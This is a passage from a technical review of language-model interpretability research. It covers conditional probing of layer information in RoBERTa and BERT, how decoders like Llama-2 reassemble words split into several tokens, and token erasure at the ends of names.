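| Property | Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | Ordinary | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| | Conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Dependency label | Ordinary | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
| | Conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
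| Named entities | Ordinary | 0.175 | 0.224 | 0.223 | 0.200 |
| | Conditional | 0.181 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | Ordinary | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| | Conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

The part-of-speech gain falls by a fifth between layers 4 and 12 under the ordinary comparison, but by only about 3% under the conditional one. Most of the apparent decay is therefore a loss of information that the embedding already had, while the information it lacked lasts almost to the end of the network. The finer tags show the same pattern. For dependency labels, the conditional comparison only narrows the differences between layers, and for named entities and sentiment it changes almost nothing.

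The effect is also small when measured by accuracy. A probe on layer 12 alone tags 96.9% of words correctly, and adding the embedding raises this to 97.5%. At layer 4, adding the embedding raises accuracy from 97.6% to 97.7%. These differences are enough to correct a claim about where part-of-speech information decays, but they would not matter much to someone who only wanted a good tagger.

The table also shows that layer 1 already provides about 85% of the largest conditional gain for part of speech and about 80% for dependency labels and named entities, but almost none for sentiment. This makes sense because the sentiment probe averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, so its embedding baseline already covers the whole sentence. The sentiment gain of 0.19 bits by layer 7 must therefore come from what the layers compute with the words, perhaps by linking a negation to the adjective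 it reverses.

### Gains from one layer to the next

A comparison with the embedding shows what has accumulated by a given layer, but not which layer added it. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore replaced the embedding with the previous layer as the baseline:

$$\text{Gain}_i = \text{Acc}([l_i; l_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(l_{i-1})$$

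Here $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of a small nonlinear probe, and $[l_i; l_{i-1}]$ is the vector from layer $i$ joined to the one from the layer before. They tested seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. One pair of tasks separates words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that have a rarer one. In the other pair, the probe has to locate a word's parent (the word that governs it) or its grandparent (the parent's parent). The averages over the seven models were:

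| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of all gains in layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Rarer part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

Most of the information about part of speech is present several layers before accuracy peaks. Kunz and Kuhlmann had expected rarer parts of speech to emerge later, since they depend more on context, but their largest gain came earlier. Accuracy improves most when the model first uses context, which suggests that much of the useful information is quite shallow. For example, detecting "the" in front of "run" may be enough to recognise it as a noun.

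In five of the seven models, including the English one, the conditional gain over the embedding dropped more steeply in later layers for words used in their rarer parts of speech than for other words. This complicates the explanation of the RoBERTa finding, because if the lasting part of the gain came from ambiguous words, the gain should have dropped least for these rarer uses. Context apparently also helps with words in their usual part of speech, possibly because the data came from only 1,000 sentences per language, so a probe on the embedding would have seen many words rarely or never.

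The exact layers are not very reliable, because the results differ so much between models. Layer 1 accounted for 55% of the gains for rarer parts of speech in the Finnish model and 3% in the Turkish one. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the cause is unclear. The measure also ignores losses, so information that fades and later returns would count twice.

### Floors and ceilings

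A gain of 0.2 bits is hard to interpret without knowing how much there was to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to place every probe score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best prediction possible from some simple information $O$, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input $I$. For a numerical target $T$, they are

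$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\text{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\text{Var}(T)}$$

where $\text{Var}(T)$ is the variance of the target and $\text{Var}(T \mid O)$ is the variance that remains once $O$ is known. If a probe on hidden states accounts for a share $R_H^2$ of the variance, its normalised score is the fraction of the gap that it covers:

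$$U_H = \frac{R_H^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

Garg re-examined the published probes for geography in Llama-2. Short letter sequences from a place's name accounted for 61% of the variation in coordinates worldwide. The probe on Llama-2-7B accounted for 88%, which closes about 70% of the gap between spelling and perfect prediction. For places within New York City, spelling accounted for 33% of the variation and the same probe for 22%. Many of those names contain a borough or a number, so the probe's score there is not evidence that the model has a map of the city.

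The same approach makes the RoBERTa figures easier to compare. If perfect prediction is the ceiling, layer 4 supplies 67% of the information about part of speech that the embedding lacks, and 60% for dependency labels, although the gains in bits differ by a factor of almost four. For sentiment, the share is 14% at layer 4 and 29% at layer 7. These percentages may be too low, because some words and sentences are ambiguous even in context and the true ceilings are therefore probably lower.

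The ceiling matters when one compares results across different texts, but not when one compares layers on the same property and text, because it is then the same for every layer. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The conditional gain for one statistic that the task requires fell from 0.58 to 0.31, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The model recovered about 95% of the available gain in both cases, so the drop does not indicate a failure of the model.

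### The choice of reader, and whether the model uses the information

Conditional probing results still depend on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$, and Hewitt and colleagues choose not to say which choice is correct. Garg gives an example with Othello-GPT, a small GPT-style model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The baseline was a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring later colour changes. Adding the hidden state to this baseline left the accuracy of linear probes unchanged at 77% when they predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, but raised it from 81% to 99% when they predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

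The model evidently tracks the board relative to the player whose turn it is. A probe must combine ownership with whose turn it is to get a piece's colour, and a linear probe cannot do this because it only adds up weighted inputs. A nonlinear probe on the hidden state alone predicted the colours with 89% accuracy. A conditional gain of zero can therefore mean that the layer adds nothing, or that the researcher chose the wrong probe or labels.

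Nobody appears to have published a conditional comparison with the embedding for the layers of a recent text decoder. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) measures V-information layer by layer in large language models, but does not condition on the embedding. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes on each layer of Alibaba's decoder Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens remain in the model's answer. The error is much higher at the embedding and drops mainly in the middle third of the network, but this study also compares separate probes rather than conditioning on the embedding.

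The RoBERTa result may not carry over to decoders. In "love is blind", a decoder cannot use "is" to identify "love" as a noun, because "is" comes after it. The maximum possible accuracy in identifying part of speech is therefore lower for a decoder. A decoder's later layers may also keep less information about the current word.

Ferrando and colleagues point out that a high score on any probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. A further problem with conditional probing is that it gives the probe a clean copy of the embedding as well as the layer's vector. RoBERTa's later layers receive only the hidden state, in which the embedding is mixed with everything the earlier layers have added, so the probe may be able to combine the embedding and the layer's vector in a way that the model cannot.

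## Assembling a split word: "poor" from "po" and "or"

The embedding of "run" identifies the word but not its part of speech. The embedding of "or" does not even identify which word it belongs to, because the same piece can end both "poor" ("po" and "or") and "error" ("err" and "or"). A decoder has to assemble such words at their last token, a process researchers call detokenization. This is probably the clearest case of layers producing something that the embeddings did not contain, but estimates of where it happens in the same model range from layer 1 to layer 15.

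### Neurons for compounds and names

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term "detokenization" to Elhage and colleagues. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found neurons in early layers that responded to words split into several tokens, such as "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes between its two matrices. They suggested that early layers turn the tokenizer's arbitrary pieces into more meaningful units, and other researchers later made this the first of four stages in an account of the layers.

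Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for such neurons in the Pythia models. They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound, they looked for neurons that were active on the whole pair but not when either word appeared with a different word. Many neurons seemed to make this distinction almost perfectly, but on a larger body of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

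Identifying a compound therefore takes a few neurons together. Gurnee and colleagues added up the activity of three neurons in one layer, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. This works because only one two-token phrase can end at any given position, and the unrelated phrases that activate one of the three neurons rarely activate the other two. A layer can therefore represent far more phrases than it has neurons. These results are correlations and do not show that later layers use the sum.

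### Words, nonwords and artificial splits

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied whole hidden states rather than individual neurons, mainly in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. They took 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position, so "ing" still came at the end. A simple classifier labelled the hidden state at the last token as a word or a nonword based on its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples.

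Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13. Some of the classifier's mistakes are understandable, such as labeling "Unitarianism" as a nonword and "nonwith" as a word.

To check whether the classifier was only detecting tokens that often occur together, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens so far also belong together but the word is incomplete. Accuracy reached only 61%. This makes co-occurrence a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, because the beginning of a word is a less distinctive sequence than the whole word.

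The test also cannot show whether the hidden state identifies the particular word. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They then used a variant of the logit lens that compares the hidden state at "ts" with the input embeddings instead of the unembedding, because they were looking for the current word and not the next one. The original word was often the closest match from layer 8 on, and in more than 80% of cases at layer 15. The rate then declined, possibly because later layers shift to predicting the next token. Misspelled words, such as "develpoment", matched the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time.

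### Patchscopes

This comparison is impossible for a word like "unhappiness", which Llama-2's tokenizer always splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", because the model has no embedding for the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues therefore turned to a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It is a form of activation patching that uses a model's own ability to write text to translate a hidden state into words:

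1. Run the model on a source prompt that contains the word, and save the hidden state at the word's last token after some layer.
2. If necessary, transform the saved vector, for instance to fit a different model.
3. Run the model on a separate target prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)".
4. At a chosen layer, replace the hidden state at the placeholder with the saved vector, and let the model continue writing.

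The logit lens is a special case of Patchscopes in which the vector goes straight to the last layer. Other Patchscopes setups allow much richer answers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama, and inserted the vector at "Wales" into a target prompt designed to elicit a description. With the vector from layers 1 and 2, the output was "Country in the United Kingdom". With the vector from layer 4, it described a royal title, and with the one from layer 6, it described Diana herself and included the years of her birth and death.

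Those years illustrate the method's main weakness, which is that the layers after the patch can add information. If the vector only identified Diana, those layers could still supply her dates. But the target prompt does not mention her, so the identification must have come from the vector.

Kaplan and colleagues inserted their vectors at the input, in place of an embedding. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full multi-token word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such vectors as input in training. No layer worked for 22.6% of words. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from the model's "inner lexicon", but the prompt may instead have failed to extract them. The successes don't prove that the model had combined the tokens into one word, because a vector that held "un", "h" and "appiness" as three separate items might also let it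 repeat the word.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the vectors function as words. Kaplan and colleagues applied a learned linear mapping to the vectors and added them to the vocabulary as new entries, with a short training run that left the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the enlarged model predicted 51.9% of tokens correctly, compared with 52.2% for the original. Basing the new entries on the average of the pieces' embeddings instead reduced accuracy to 47.3%.

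### Gathering the pieces and retrieving the word

Kaplan and colleagues propose that detokenization has two steps. Attention first moves information from the word's earlier tokens to its last token. The MLPs then retrieve a vector for the whole word and add it to the residual stream.

For the first step, they measured how much attention the second token of a two-token word gives to the first, using 5,571 such words. They compared this with the attention that single-token words give to the token before them. Attention was higher within split words in layers 1 and 2, counting the first layer as 0, and lower in most later layers.

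For the second step, they applied their version of the logit lens to the output of each MLP at the end of misspelled words. In 70% of cases, the output of at least one MLP matched the intended word, typically a few layers before the hidden state did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs that matched the whole word. These outputs came from about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

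That result is partly circular, because the same match with the word's embedding determined both which outputs to delete and whether the deletion had worked. A test with capital cities avoids the problem. Llama-2-7B gave the right capital for 88% of countries whose names had been split in two. Deleting random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, while deleting those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%, so the model evidently uses the matching outputs.

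### Pairs of words that share a piece

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, designed an experiment to separate the role of attention from that of the MLP. They also used Llama-2-7B and counted layers from 0, so their layer 1 is the second layer.

They started with words that have their own token, and ran the model on each word whole and split in two. Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two resulting hidden states near the end of the network:

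$$\text{canonicity} = \cos\big(h^{30}_{\text{split}},\ h^{30}_{\text{whole}}\big)$$

Here $h^{30}_{\text{split}}$ is the hidden state at the last piece after layer 30, and $h^{30}_{\text{whole}}$ is the hidden state at the single token after the same layer.

Because a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity, Busigin and Pinter checked the score against the model's predictions. For the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the most likely next token was the same after the split word as after the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the lowest fifth. The splits that work are not always the ones a person would choose. The model reassembles "advanced" from "ad" and "vanced" but not from "advance" and "d". After "advance" and "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

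Busigin and Pinter then assembled more than 6,000 pairs of each of two kinds, always matching a split that works with one that fails:

| Shared piece | Split that works | Split that fails | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) | The first piece, through attention |
| First | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) | The last piece itself |

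The numbers in brackets are canonicity scores. In the first kind of pair, "or" has the same embedding in both runs, so anything that distinguishes "poor" from "error" at that position must come through attention. In the second kind, attention can only bring in information about "fo", which is the same in both runs.

The experiment copies the output of one component, at the last piece, from the successful run into the failed one. Suppose it is the attention output of layer 1, copied from "po" and "or" into the run on "err" and "or". If that output carries what matters, the final hidden state should come to resemble "poor". On average, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 in the successful run itself. The patch therefore closed about half of the gap:

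$$\frac{0.69 - 0.44}{0.91 - 0.44} \approx 53\%$$

No other single component had as large an effect in these pairs. The patch also raised the share of cases in which the model's most likely next token matched the one for the whole successful word, from 3.5% to 27.6%. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word raised this share only to 3.9%.

In pairs that share their first piece, the same patch closed 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs in the two runs were nearly identical. Patching the output of layer 1's MLP instead closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention passes on information about the earlier piece, and that the MLP combines it with the last piece.

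The evidence for attention's role is strong. In a similar test on ordinary two-word phrases that share their second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention patch closed only 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. So attention at layer 1 does not have this large an effect everywhere.

The evidence for the MLP is weaker. Its output at "lder" would depend on "lder" even if it had not combined that piece with "fo", so the patch may work partly by passing the identity of the last piece to later layers. A better control would take the MLP output at "lder" from a word with a different beginning. Deleting the MLP's output at layer 1 lowers canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, so that output contributes something, but deleting the MLP's output at layer 0 lowers canonicity by a similar amount.

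Busigin and Pinter also traced the attention effect to individual heads. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, more than the 24% expected from adding the separate effects. Nearly all of this comes from the content that the heads copy from the first piece rather than from how strongly they attend to it.

The heads' outputs do not yet represent "poor". Their average cosine similarity with the whole word's embedding is only 0.053, while two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative. Busigin and Pinter describe the signal as a nudge towards the word.

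### Does the MLP look the word up?

An influential account treats MLPs as key-value memories. Each neuron has a key, which is the input pattern that activates it, and a value, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Kaplan and colleagues draw on this account when they describe MLPs as retrieving words. In the simplest version of the account, the model would store "poor" as an entry and either find it or not.

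Busigin and Pinter tested for this all-or-nothing behaviour by multiplying the MLP's output at layer 1 by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at the normal strength of $\alpha = 1$, then declined. They argue that the lack of a threshold rules out discrete retrieval of a stored word, because a partial signal produces a partly assembled word.

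The smooth response does count against a mechanism that needs the complete entry to succeed at all. But they scaled the MLP's output, not its input. Suppose the MLP had looked up a stored vector $v$ and added it to a hidden state $x$. Scaling would then give

$$x + \alpha v$$

which also changes smoothly with $\alpha$. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can use a weaker or stronger version of the signal, but says little about how the MLP produced it. A more direct test would gradually strengthen the attention signal that goes into the MLP, and see whether the output changes gradually or jumps.

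The two accounts may not differ much. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that several vectors, possibly from more than one layer, combine to form a word. The overlapping neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found would also fit such a lexicon better than one with a separate entry for each word.

The findings on depth still conflict. Kaplan and colleagues find that the MLPs begin to retrieve words around layers 3 and 4, while Busigin and Pinter find that deleting any one MLP's output after layer 3 leaves canonicity above 0.93. Different measures may explain this. Kaplan and colleagues chose word by word which outputs to delete, and naming a country's capital may depend on details that hardly affect the overall similarity of two vectors.

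### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differed only in their first piece, such as "ant", "ic", "ipa", "tion" and "part", "ic", "ipa", "tion". They patched the entire hidden state at the last piece, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which the patch closed 80% of the gap. In Llama-2-7B, this was layer 2 for words in two pieces, layer 5 for words in three and layer 6 for words in six.

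The middle pieces seem to relay information from earlier pieces to later ones. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden state at one middle piece with the state from the failed run, canonicity at the end of the word fell, even though the piece was the same in both runs. Each middle piece mattered for only two or three layers, and this window started roughly one layer later for each position further along the word. Replacing all the middle pieces at layer 2 lowered canonicity by 9% in three-piece words and by 21% in five-piece words.

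In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes to find intermediate stages of a different kind. The tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The researchers could read "Lay" at the second piece after the first layer, and "Layla" at the last piece after the fifth. Similar partial words appeared in several languages, including English and Gujarati. The model therefore seems to combine shorter units into longer ones, some of which are not words.

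Depth also varies between models. Busigin and Pinter repeated their experiments on twelve models from eight families and found both steps in all of them, but at different speeds. The following table gives the layer at which patching the hidden state first closes 80% of the gap:

| How the model encodes position | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE) | 6, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
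| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | BLOOM-7B1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5, including GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Attention compares vectors, so it needs some way to represent their order. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2, add a different vector to the embedding at each position. To find the preceding token, these models have to learn that position 41 comes just before position 42. Rotary encoding rotates the vectors so that their comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the attention score that grows with distance.

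Busigin and Pinter suggest that this gives rotary models easier access to the preceding piece, but they have not tested the explanation. With only twelve models, other differences between them could contribute. The most closely matched models in their data are GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-1.3B, which share a tokenizer and training data. GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, reaches 80% at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5, though GPT-J is also more than four times as large.

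Factors other than position encoding may also matter. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (Peng, Chai and Søgaard, 2025) compared combinations of subword vectors with whole-word vectors across the layers of five model families and found three distinct patterns.

### What GPT-2's weights reveal

All these experiments depend on the choice of words. Kamoda and colleagues avoided this by studying the weights of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. In the first layer, the input at each position is just a token embedding $e$ plus a position vector $p$, which the model rescales by dividing by a number $\sigma$. The score that determines how much attention position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ therefore splits into six terms:

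$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^{\top} + p_i W p_j^{\top} + p_i W e_j^{\top} + e_i W p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^{\top} + b\, p_j^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

The matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are fixed weights that differ for each attention head. The first term depends on the two tokens but, apart from the rescaling, not on their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token as "iens" and calculated this term for every token in the vocabulary. In heads 4 and 7, " sap", which completes "sapiens", scored highest. "Al", as in "Aliens", came second in head 7. In the same head, " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael" scored high when the current token was " Jackson".

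Another test checked whether each head gives higher scores to tokens that often precede the current token in web text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, head 7 averaged 0.88, while several other heads were at or below chance. The two terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. Together, these tendencies direct attention to a nearby token that is likely to belong to the same word.

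This shows where attention tends to go, but not what it copies or what the MLP does with it. The tendency also seems to be only the start of assembling the word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, patching the whole hidden state after layer 1 closed just 2.3% of the gap, and it took until layer 7 to close 80%. Kamoda and colleagues add that single-token words do not need to be combined with the token before them, and that their analysis does not explain how the model avoids combining them.

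### Why the estimates range from layer 1 to layer 15

Differences between models cannot explain the range of estimates for Llama-2-7B:

| Test | Words | Depth in Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one component | One token, artificially split in two | Largest effect at layer 1 |
| Writing out the word through Patchscopes | Always split by the tokenizer | Best at layers 5–7 |
| Telling words from nonwords | Always split by the tokenizer | Best at layer 13 |
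| Matching the word's own embedding | One token, artificially split | Best at layer 15 |

Patching shows when information from the first piece reaches the last, which is the start of the process. The model then has nearly 30 more layers to turn that information into the hidden state that Busigin and Pinter score at layer 30. The last piece apparently contains most of the necessary information very early. A linear probe at layer 2 could already distinguish splits that would succeed from those that would fail, scoring 0.94 on the scale Kamoda and colleagues used. That score is somewhat inflated because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits.

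Patchscopes requires more, because the early layers must be able to process the vector as if it were an input embedding. The peak may also come later, at layers 5 to 7, because these words are rarer and often have more than two pieces.

The strictest test requires the hidden state at "ts" to be closer to the embedding of "cats" than to any other embedding in the vocabulary. The residual stream still contains the embedding of "ts", so the layers have to add enough of the "cats" embedding to outweigh it. A model could have all the information it needs about the word well before that happens.

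Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, provide some evidence that it does. They gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters, then checked whether the original tokens appeared among the five closest embeddings at any position. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of the tokens were recoverable in early layers, and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers. Removing the directions that correspond to these tokens made the model's answers much worse if the removal began in the early layers, but hardly affected them if it began after the late rise in recovery. Some of this difference is to be expected, because starting earlier alters more layers.

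Yang and colleagues' comparison between models shows that a close match with the vocabulary is a poor guide to whether a model can use a word. On one set of easy science questions, at most 54% of tokens were recoverable in Qwen2.5-7B, but switching to single characters lowered its accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 70% were recoverable, yet accuracy fell by 36 points. Early attention again seems to matter more, since fewer tokens were recoverable in all three models when the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers.

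The best estimate for Llama-2-7B is that assembly begins at layer 1 and is mostly complete by layer 2 for common words split into two tokens, and by about layer 6 for longer words. This estimate comes entirely from words that also have a token of their own, because measuring canonicity requires a whole-word version for comparison. Rare words, technical terms and most names have no whole-word version, so researchers have to rely on indirect signs such as token erasure, where a probe's ability to recover the tokens of a word or name drops sharply at the last token.

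## Names and the fading of token identity: "Star Wars"

Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits "Star Wars" into "Star" and "Wars", neither of which refers to a film. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models handle such cases with an implicit vocabulary, a store of units of meaning that the tokenizer does not list. It would include names, idioms such as "break a leg", and split words such as "northeastern", which Llama-2 receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The idea resembles the inner lexicon that Kaplan and colleagues propose, but it is based on different evidence, namely that a probe can no longer identify a name's tokens at the end of the name.

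### Probing for current and previous tokens

Feucht and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden state at "Wars" also stores "Star". They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, including the embeddings and the final output. Each probe takes the hidden state at one position and scores every token in the vocabulary. Separate probes predict the token at that position, the next token, and each of the three previous tokens. They trained the probes on a 428,000-token sample of the Pile, a large and varied text collection.

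On new text from the Pile, the probes for current and previous tokens gradually became less accurate with depth, while the probe for the next token improved. Feucht and colleagues then turned to CounterFact, a set of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", and kept only the prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7B). At the last token of the subject's name, accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply within the early layers. This drop, called token erasure, did not appear at other positions in the same prompts.

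The same drop appeared in 500 Wikipedia articles, at the last tokens of both split words and names, so the short prompts did not cause it. It was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. When a name was a single token, the token before it stayed readable nearly 100% of the time, more often than at ordinary positions. This is consistent with erasure coming from merging tokens into a unit, because the word before a one-token name is not part of the name.

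A shortage of names in the probes' training data probably does not explain the collapse, since the first and middle tokens of the same names do not show it. Feucht and colleagues also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the training text. The median was zero for both names and other sequences, and removing the few common sequences did not change the result.

These checks address rare sequences but not names the model hasn't learned, because the CounterFact test excluded prompts the model got wrong. We can't tell from that test whether the name of an invented town or an obscure person would show the same drop.

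### Finding units by their erasure

If erasure marks the end of a unit, it should be possible to search a text for units by looking for erasure. Feucht and colleagues first measure how much less probable the correct token becomes, according to the probes, between layer 1 and layer 9 (counting the first layer as 0):

$$\delta(t,i) = P^{(1)}(\text{token}_{t+i} \mid h_t^{1}) - P^{(9)}(\text{token}_{t+i} \mid h_t^{9})$$

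Here $h_t^{l}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$, and $i$ is the offset of the token that the probe looks for, so $i = -1$ means the previous token. The erasure score of a sequence of $n$ tokens, from position $p$ to position $q$, is then

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\, w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2) \,\big]}{2n+1}$$

The weight $w(t,i)$ is 1 if the token at $t+i$ is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. Forgetting a token inside the sequence therefore raises the score, and forgetting one outside lowers it.

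Take "Calgary" in "go to Calgary", which Llama-2 receives as "Cal", "g" and "ary". The drops below are invented:

| Hidden state at | Token the probe looks for | Drop | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ary" | "ary" | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| "ary" | "g" | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| "ary" | "Cal" | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| "g" | "Cal" | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| "g" | "to" | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Cal" | "to" | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Cal" | "go" | 0.1 | −0.1 |

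The contributions add up to 2.1, and dividing by seven gives a score of 0.30. The shorter sequence "g" and "ary" leaves out "Cal", so the two drops for "Cal" count against the score. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5, and the score is only 0.10.

To segment a text, the algorithm scores every possible sequence and accepts the one with the highest score. It then repeatedly accepts the next highest that does not overlap with any already accepted, until it has covered the text. In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, the highest-scoring sequences were "dramatic" (0.58), "twists" (0.56) and "low bass" (0.42), while ", and fast whole" scored 0.02.

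A high score can reflect more than erasure. In a two-token sequence, only two of the score's five terms concern tokens inside the sequence, so erasing those tokens can contribute at most 0.4. The word "storm", split into two tokens, scored 0.72 on text from the Pile. By the formula, the rest must come from earlier tokens outside the word that became easier to read between layers 1 and 9.

Feucht and colleagues built a vocabulary for each model from the multi-token segments that occurred more than once in the 500 Wikipedia articles. The Llama-2-7B vocabulary had 1,808 sequences, and 44.9% of them were split words or names. These made up only 1.6% of the split words and names in the articles, and the share fell to 0.2% or 0.3% with four other choices of final layer. The Llama-3-8B vocabulary had 892 sequences, of which only 5% were split words or names, and these made up at most 0.1% of the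 split words and names in the articles.

Some of these results are less bad than they look. Words that occurred only once could never enter the list. Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large as Llama-2's, so fewer of its words need to be assembled from several tokens. Many of its sequences were phrases such as "gold medalists", which might be real units, but there is no reference list of the units a model uses to check them against. Still, the highest-scoring sequence in one article was a full stop followed by "After the Games she commented" and a quotation mark, which is hard to see as a unit of meaning. Erasure is clear when averaged over thousands of names, but the score is a poor way to pick out individual ones.

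### What the layers add at the end of a name

Erasure shows what becomes hard to read at that position, but not what the layers write there. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied what the layers write by giving the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models should complete with "Apple".

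They applied the logit lens to the last token of the subject and took the 50 highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man" in layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They calculated the attributes rate, the share of the 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, much higher than at the first token of the name or at the position after the name. Averaging the embeddings of the name's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

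Most of these facts seem to come from MLPs. When Geva and colleagues deleted the output of ten consecutive early MLPs at the last token of the name, the attributes rate in layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Deleting attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. This may not hold for all models, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early attention contributes more than the MLPs at this position in models based on Qwen.

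Later layers use the result. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. When the attention layers received the subject's hidden states from an earlier layer instead of the current ones, they produced the answer up to 50% less often, so they need the added information and not just the name's tokens.

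Patchscopes gives a more detailed picture of the early layers. In the "Diana, Princess of Wales" example from the previous section, the description moved from a country to Diana by layer 6. Ghandeharioun and colleagues saw a similar progression at the last token of "Alexander the Great", where the descriptions moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The state seems to take in tokens from further and further back.

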